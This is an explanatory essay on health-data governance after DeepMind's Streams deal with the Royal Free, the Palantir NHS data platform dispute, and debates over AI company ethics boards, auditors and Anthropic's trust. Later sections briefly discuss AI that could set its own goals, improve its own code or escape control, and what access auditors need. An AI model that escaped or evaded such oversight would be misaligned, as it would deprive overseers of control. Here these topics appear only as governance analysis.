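The government's announcement, *New guidance to help NHS patients benefit from digital technology* (2018), does not mention DeepMind. It lists four aims: a good deal for taxpayers, clear rules on protecting data, products that suit the NHS, and faster access to the best technology. *Ethics is our competitive advantage* (2019), by Joshi and Morley, two officials who worked on digital health policy, presents responsible technology as a benefit to the British economy as well as to society.

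The code also acknowledged sources that were not about Streams. LexBlog notes that the department designed it to supplement the Data Ethics Framework, government guidance on using data in the public sector published on 30 August 2018. The introduction to the 2019 version cites four principles from a 2015 report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that studies ethical questions in medicine. The council's *Government ‘Code of Conduct for data-driven health and care technology’ references Nuffield* (2019) lists them as respect for persons, respect for human rights, participation, and accounting for decisions. The council published these principles in the same year as the first Streams agreement, long before the controversy.

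Lawyers and journalists linked the code to DeepMind. The law firm Taylor Wessing used the Royal Free deal to illustrate the problem and blamed a template NHS contract that nobody had adapted sufficiently. It thought the code's principles "would go some way to preventing failures such as this". This is plausible for the contract, but better drafting could not have given the test the legal basis it lacked. Digital Health mentioned the code alongside Streams and care.data as evidence that the field was controversial. Mondaq's *UK guidance for developers of health care software and technologies* described the code more vaguely as a response to "early issues" with algorithms in healthcare.

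DeepMind appeared as a good example when the department launched the revised version. Computer Weekly's account of the launch cites DeepMind's work on one million anonymised eye scans from Moorfields, alongside projects in Oxford and at Imperial College London.

DeepMind may also have influenced thinking through its public engagement. In 2017 it hired the research company Ipsos MORI and others to ask patients, the public and health workers how technology companies should work with the NHS. Participants wanted projects to address current problems, reduce social inequalities and have a measurable effect on care. They also wanted transparency, secure data, and collaboration with patients and clinicians. In *Bringing the public along on the health tech revolution*, Ipsos's Duxbury wrote that these six principles "very much overlap" with the code's ten.

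Duxbury was welcoming a code that the government had already published, and she did not claim that officials had used the DeepMind work. The two could easily overlap because both groups were answering the same well-known worries. Her point about transparency was more useful. Some people did not know that private companies already helped to deliver NHS care, and she warned that telling the public about a partnership without explaining why it was needed could lead them to opt out.

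The strongest case that the affair influenced policy is indirect. Streams gave MPs and peers a vivid example when they called for national guidance, and the department published some within months. But Digital Health had reported earlier in 2018 that a code was expected, and the government already wanted to make more of NHS data under its industrial strategy for the life sciences. The affair probably added urgency and may have drawn attention to fair returns for the NHS, but the available documents do not show that it was the reason for the code.

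### What replaced the code, and what became binding

The first version of the code was voluntary, although the government said it would look to enforce its standards later, according to Pinsent Masons' *Code on data-driven health technologies developed in the UK*. In January 2021 NHSX, then the unit in charge of NHS technology policy, replaced the code with *A guide to good practice for digital and data-driven health technologies*. Covington's *UK's Department of Health and Social Care publishes updated guidance* (2021) says the guide's twelve principles set out what the NHS looks for when it buys technology. Addleshaw Goddard's *Good practice for digital health technologies* notes that suppliers were now told to review and abide by the Data Ethics Framework.

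In spring 2021 the NHS also introduced the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a set of checks on areas such as clinical safety and data protection. These gave the principles some force through purchasing, because a supplier that ignored them might lose a sale, but departing from good practice was not in itself illegal. The same applies to the principle most relevant to the vague purpose of the 2015 contract, that developers should start with the problem they want to solve. NHS England's *Understanding if digital technologies or AI are the right solution*, last reviewed in January 2023, calls this essential but "not legally required".

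The law did become stricter, but not in response to the affair. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, before *New Scientist* revealed the scale of the transfer. The regulation, which took effect in May 2018, made privacy impact assessments compulsory for high-risk uses of data and placed some duties directly on data processors. These rules address two weaknesses of the Streams deal more firmly than any clause of the code.

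### The dispute over Palantir's data platform

In 2023 the NHS announced the Federated Data Platform, a later test of whether it had kept to the lessons of the Streams affair. The platform uses software from Palantir, an American data-analytics company, to connect information that NHS organisations hold in separate systems. Palantir won the lead role in a seven-year contract worth £330 million.

In July 2026 NHS England admitted that the platform's privacy impact assessment had misdescribed who could see patients' records. Palantir staff could view identifiable data in part of the system, and the assessment had not disclosed the full arrangement. Stan (2026) reports in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data* that the admission followed a request from the National Data Guardian, which could not verify that the access was necessary and warned that trust erodes quickly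 when such access comes as a surprise. NHS England said it was correcting the error and apologised "for any confusion this has caused".

The health innovation minister, James Frith, told MPs in a letter dated 21 August that about 60,000 more people had opted out of data sharing in four months. He was worried about mistrust of Palantir, but attributed the rise to media interest rather than to anything the programme had done. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*, puts the increase at about 0.1% of England's population. About 20,000 people had opted out when the NHS announced the platform. The largest rise came in 2021, when a plan to collect GP records for research and planning pushed the opt-out rate from below 1% to above 5%, or more than two million people.

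By the end of September, more than 44,000 people had filed legal objections to the platform's use of their records, in a campaign by the group 38 Degrees. They relied on a GDPR right that obliges an organisation to stop processing a person's data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Some of the opposition concerns Palantir's work for the Israeli military and American immigration enforcement, so the figure does not measure worries about privacy alone.

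NHS England said that it would respond under data protection law, that NHS organisations remained in control of their data, and that suppliers could not use it for their own purposes. According to *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026), Palantir replied that it handles the data only on the NHS's instructions and keeps it in the UK. The company said that trusts using its software had recorded 117,000 additional operations, and cited a 14.3% cut in discharge delays for long-stay patients.

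The first of these benefits is now in serious doubt. The Office for Statistics Regulation warned that there was no evidence that the technology had helped deliver the 117,000 operations. NHS England had also published a list of 137 hospital trusts that it said were "live" and "realising benefits". *NHS England reportedly deletes misleading Palantir benefits list* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it deleted the list in November after 29 of the trusts said they were not using all or most of the system. The replacement page said that early users were seeing "real results". The platform may still have benefits, and many trusts on the list did not dispute their entries.

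Any comparison between Streams and the Palantir contract is an interpretation, and the cases differ in important ways. The Royal Free made its deal with DeepMind alone and told patients nothing. The Palantir contract is a national programme that the public has known about since 2023. The NHS pays Palantir for software, while DeepMind supplied its app free and received a hospital group's records to test it. The ICO found the Royal Free's disclosure unlawful. In the Palantir case, NHS England admitted that a document was inaccurate.

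The privacy assessment is still the most relevant part of the comparison. The Federated Data Platform had one, but it was wrong about access by the supplier's staff, one of the points on which patients most needed accurate information. NHS England says it controls the data, but that does not resolve this complaint, just as being the data controller did not excuse the Royal Free's failure to inform patients.

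As of 12 November 2026, ministers were still considering whether to extend Palantir's contract to 2029. Several campaign groups wanted the NHS to wind it down in 2027, while Palantir said ending it would be "putting politics above patients".

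## What do Mustafa Suleyman and the critics conclude about companies overseeing themselves?

Suleyman spent much of his decade at DeepMind trying to give outsiders a way to check the company, and by 2023 he thought most of those attempts had failed. He has since put more faith in outside audits, disclosure to third parties and regulation. Critics of company ethics boards had wanted similar constraints years earlier, but they still disagree with him about why these efforts failed. Suleyman puts much of the blame on the public campaign against ATEAC, while the critics blame the power a company keeps over any board it creates.

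### What Suleyman admitted about Streams

Suleyman first argued for outside scrutiny only of DeepMind Health. When he set up its review panel, he said the unit needed outspoken critics who were free to publish. In July 2017, after the ICO's ruling, Suleyman and King admitted that they had underestimated the complexity of the NHS, the rules on patient data and the fears that a well-known technology company would arouse. They also wrote that they "got that wrong" when they thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians and gave patients and the public no part in shaping it.

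They also said that the 2015 contract should have included much more detail about the project and its rules for handling data, and that DeepMind should have announced the work when it began.

The two men's admission concerned openness, not breaking the law. They stressed that the ICO's findings were about the Royal Free and that DeepMind had acted on the trust's instructions. Most of the remedies they listed, such as publishing contracts and holding public events, depended on DeepMind's continuing goodwill. The planned Verifiable Data Audit went further, because its tamper-evident log would let a hospital check for itself how DeepMind had used its records.

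### The safety board of 2015 and the talks on independence

DeepMind's founders had tried a more ambitious kind of oversight before the health unit existed. When Google bought the company in 2014, they made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. Its subject was the long-term danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, and it had nothing to do with patient records.

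Sebastian Mallaby describes this board in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis. The board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and settled nothing. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, both attended. That December Musk helped found OpenAI, a rival laboratory, with Hoffman among its backers. *Book review*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Mallaby's account, in which Hassabis was angry and felt that both guests had betrayed his trust by using what they learnt at the meeting against him.

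Hassabis saw it that way. Musk had another motive: he was alarmed that Google's co-founder Larry Page considered it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Whoever was right, the meeting showed how hard it was to find outside overseers. In 2015 few people outside DeepMind knew enough about AGI to oversee it, and some of those who did were potential competitors.

The founders next tried to change DeepMind's legal form. Suleyman described the plan in a 2023 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. DeepMind would have become a "global interest company", legally required to consider everyone its decisions affected. It would have been a company limited by guarantee, a British form common among charities, with no shareholders. Its charter would have included an ethics and safety mission, and the company could have spent much of its income on scientific and social projects.

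According to Mallaby, one proposal was for a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If the board decided by simple majority, neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could have won a contested vote without the support of at least two independents. ATEAC and the health panel never had that kind of power.

Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Alphabet "got cold feet" after watching ATEAC collapse, because it expected the same trouble from an independent DeepMind. His explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had recently ended the talks on DeepMind's independence, some two years after ATEAC closed. Alphabet also had an obvious commercial reason to refuse. Suleyman has said that Google was DeepMind's only customer, so Alphabet would have kept paying for a laboratory it no longer controlled.

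### Suleyman's verdict in 2022 and 2023

Suleyman left DeepMind in 2019 for a policy job at Google, and in 2022 he joined the investment firm Greylock. Greylock's announcement, *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, includes a podcast transcript in which Hoffman, a partner there, asked him about the safety board. Suleyman said that they had made many mistakes in setting it up and added, "I'm not sure that we can say it was definitely successful." He was referring to that board and DeepMind's wider governance. Neither man mentioned Streams or Hoffman's presence at the 2015 meeting.

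In the same conversation he called for "radical experimentation" with oversight and urged companies to share their results quickly, including the failures. But Google and DeepMind published no report on the safety board, and the public learnt about its meeting years later, mainly from journalists and authors.

Suleyman was blunter in 2023, when he and Michael Bhaskar published *The Coming Wave*, a book about the dangers of AI and biotechnology. By then he was running Inflection AI, a chatbot company he had founded with Hoffman and others. He told 80,000 Hours that he had spent a huge amount of his time at DeepMind trying to make external oversight a core part of its governance, and that this had been painful because "power doesn't want that".

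Suleyman called ATEAC a first step towards real outside scrutiny. He conceded that its members would have had no legal power to block a technology and would have depended on what the company chose to show them. But he thought its end was "a complete travesty" and blamed cancel culture. As he remembered it, three of the nine members resigned within a week, followed by Kay Coles James, the conservative whose appointment had caused the protest.

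Other accounts do not support those details. Google had named eight members, and reports at the time mention only one who withdrew. James was still on the council when Google cancelled it. Suleyman may have been thinking of DeepMind Health's panel, which did have nine members. The errors matter because they make the members' departures the cause of the collapse. He also mentioned campaigners on Twitter and university campuses but not the Google employees who petitioned against James. Google closed the council under pressure from its own staff, while most members were still willing to serve.

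Suleyman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised a difficult problem. Sharing power with the wider public would mean giving influence to many people whose views Google's staff would find offensive. Suleyman agreed, and said that people must learn to sit down with those they fundamentally disagree with. This is a good argument for a politically mixed board, but a less persuasive defence of how Google set up ATEAC, because the company chose every member itself and so had to answer for each choice.

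When Wiblin asked what a laboratory could realistically do next, Suleyman replied, "I'm really stuck." He supported letting academics test and audit AI models, but feared that they would soon take jobs at competitors and bring what they had learnt with them. The philosopher Toby Ord had visited DeepMind almost every week for years. Suleyman valued the visits but did not consider them a practical form of oversight.

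Suleyman preferred professional security testers, an idea he had discussed with Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency. Testing firms lose business if they leak secrets, but they can state publicly whether a company meets a standard. DeepMind Health's panel had shown on a small scale that this can work when it hired analysts to test the security of Streams. For the larger threats in his book, Suleyman looked to governments, saying that regulation was how things were "going to really change".

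### His position at Microsoft

Suleyman has led Microsoft's AI division since 2024, and his statements there are about advanced AI in general. In a December 2025 interview with Bloomberg, he named three capabilities that would make AI more dangerous: setting its own goals, improving its own code and acting autonomously. As AI systems approach these capabilities, he wanted more transparency, audits and government involvement, and for companies to declare how close their systems were. He said Microsoft would not continue developing a system that might escape control until it could prove that the system would remain safe.

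The interviewer asked how anyone could be confident of that. Microsoft had recently cut off some services to Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that the services might be supporting mass surveillance. The company had earlier said it had no evidence of any breach of its terms. Suleyman praised the newspaper's reporting and said that the most a company could do was audit its systems and quickly remove customers who broke the rules. His example weakens his case for relying on a company's own checks, since reporters found what Microsoft had missed. In the Streams affair, too, a magazine revealed how much data DeepMind held.

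On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a code of conduct for developing its models. The code sets out a chain of command and is meant to keep people in control. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports that Suleyman called on the leading laboratories to coordinate, which he said "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". Two days earlier Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had promised independent evaluators permanent access to his company on the same terms as employees. Suleyman said laboratories had discussed such evaluators for years, but nobody had settled who would be neutral, what the job would involve, when it would start or what role regulators would play. He would not say whether Microsoft was joining any safety pact.

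A week later he argued that people should not automatically see regulation as bad (Gao, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*). On 30 November he told Axios that companies should stop entirely if they cannot align a model, that is, make it reliably act in people's interests. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quotes him as saying "if we can't align it we should not build it".

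These positions are stricter than those he held in 2017, when his remedies for Streams were mostly voluntary. But he doesn't make clear in any of these interviews who would decide that a model had failed the test. If Microsoft decides, new management could drop its promise, the same weakness that DeepMind Health's reviewers identified in 2018.

### The case against company boards, and the replies

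Critics often say that an ethics board lends a company credibility without restraining it. Suleyman's description of ATEAC supports them, since its members could not have blocked anything or demanded information. Defenders can reply that the right to speak publicly is a form of power. Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns, is a test case. In 2022 most of its ethics board voted against a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. The chief executive then announced a plan to develop such drones for use against school shooters. Nine members resigned in public and Axon paused the project, so the board did have influence, but using it meant losing most of its members.

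The criticism that a company can dissolve its board is harder to answer, because that is roughly what happened to DeepMind Health's panel. A company can reduce the risk by making the board a separate legal entity with its own money. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post, by paying $130 million into a trust in 2019. Even then, the board may depend on the company for more money when that runs out.

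*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes five choices a company has to make: the board's legal structure, its responsibilities, its membership, its resources, and how it reaches decisions and whether they bind the company. It mentions ATEAC as a warning about membership. The paper is useful as a list of options, but it cannot make a company choose the ones that limit its own power. DeepMind's failed talks with Alphabet suggest that a serious proposal is most likely to fail when the company has to accept those limits.

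Critics also complain that companies choose the people who judge them. Suleyman picked the health panel himself, and its members thought this was a flaw. The panel still criticised DeepMind's business model and its explanation of its link to Google, so choosing the members does not guarantee a company a friendly report. The safety board had a different problem, because Musk was independent of Google but had interests of his own. That is a reason to prefer professional auditors with a duty of confidentiality to famous outsiders, provided the auditors can still publish their conclusions.

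The broadest objection is that voluntary ethics takes the place of law. Ben Wagner argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that companies and governments were turning to ethics as an easier alternative to binding rules. This did not happen with Streams, where the ICO investigated and ruled against the Royal Free even though the panel existed. The risk is greater where no law yet applies. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that signing voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 had let Inflection help shape the debate. A company in that position may also shape the rules in its favour. Suleyman acknowledged a similar problem when he argued for limits on releasing powerful models for anyone to use, saying that he had a conflict of interest as the head of a rival company.

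Defenders answer that voluntary scrutiny can start before legislators agree on anything, and can cover more than the law requires. No law required DeepMind to give critics a budget or let them publish without its approval. The panel's two reports are also a large part of why anyone can now judge DeepMind Health's conduct. The safety board left no such record, so historians have to rely on the memories of people who fell out with each other. These are good reasons to have voluntary oversight alongside regulation, but not in place of it, and Suleyman no longer argues for replacing regulation. Mallaby, who wrote a history of DeepMind, says in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that the sooner regulation comes, the better.

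### How the panel compares with two newer arrangements

Much of this dispute is about four questions: who appoints the overseers, who can dissolve the oversight body, what it has a right to access, and what happens if the company ignores it. The table uses these questions to analyze the DeepMind Health panel and two arrangements that were in the news in late 2026.

One is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. The other is a promise by six companies to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported in December that the six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The promise is part of the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in September.

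| Question | Review panel | Anthropic's trust | Outside auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseers? | DeepMind | Anthropic chose the first trustees, who elect their successors. | Each company hires its own. |
| Who can dissolve the body? | DeepMind or its owner | The trust has no end date, but its powers can change by amendment. | A company could withdraw, because the commitment is voluntary. |
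| What access does it have by right? | Broad access, but only by agreement with DeepMind | The directors it elects have a legal right to see company records. | Not yet clear |
| What happens if the company ignores it? | The panel could publish its criticism. | The trust can replace directors. | No known penalty |

The trust is by far the strongest of the three on the last question, because it elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Its trustees may not directly own shares in the company. But according to Fortune's October 2026 report on the filing, a single share, held through a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The trust's independence therefore depends heavily on who must agree to an amendment. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees'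 consent. That makes the trust harder to remove than DeepMind's panel, but not impossible to remove.

The way the auditors are appointed looks like a weakness, since the companies they examine will choose and pay them. Audits can still work under this arrangement. Listed companies also choose their financial auditors, but the law requires the audit, sets standards for it and punishes auditors who fail to meet them. The AI commitments have no comparable legal backing.

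Access may matter more. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only put questions to a model and read its answers will miss a good deal. They recommend access to the model's inner workings and to documents about how the company trained and tested it. The DeepMind panel did well by that standard, since it had unredacted contracts and visited the data centre. Amodei's promise to independent evaluators could go further, though it binds only Anthropic.

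Minimum standards for the six companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are due to have hired the auditors. The six include Google, which closed both the review panel and ATEAC, but not Microsoft, although Suleyman has called for laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities to outsiders.
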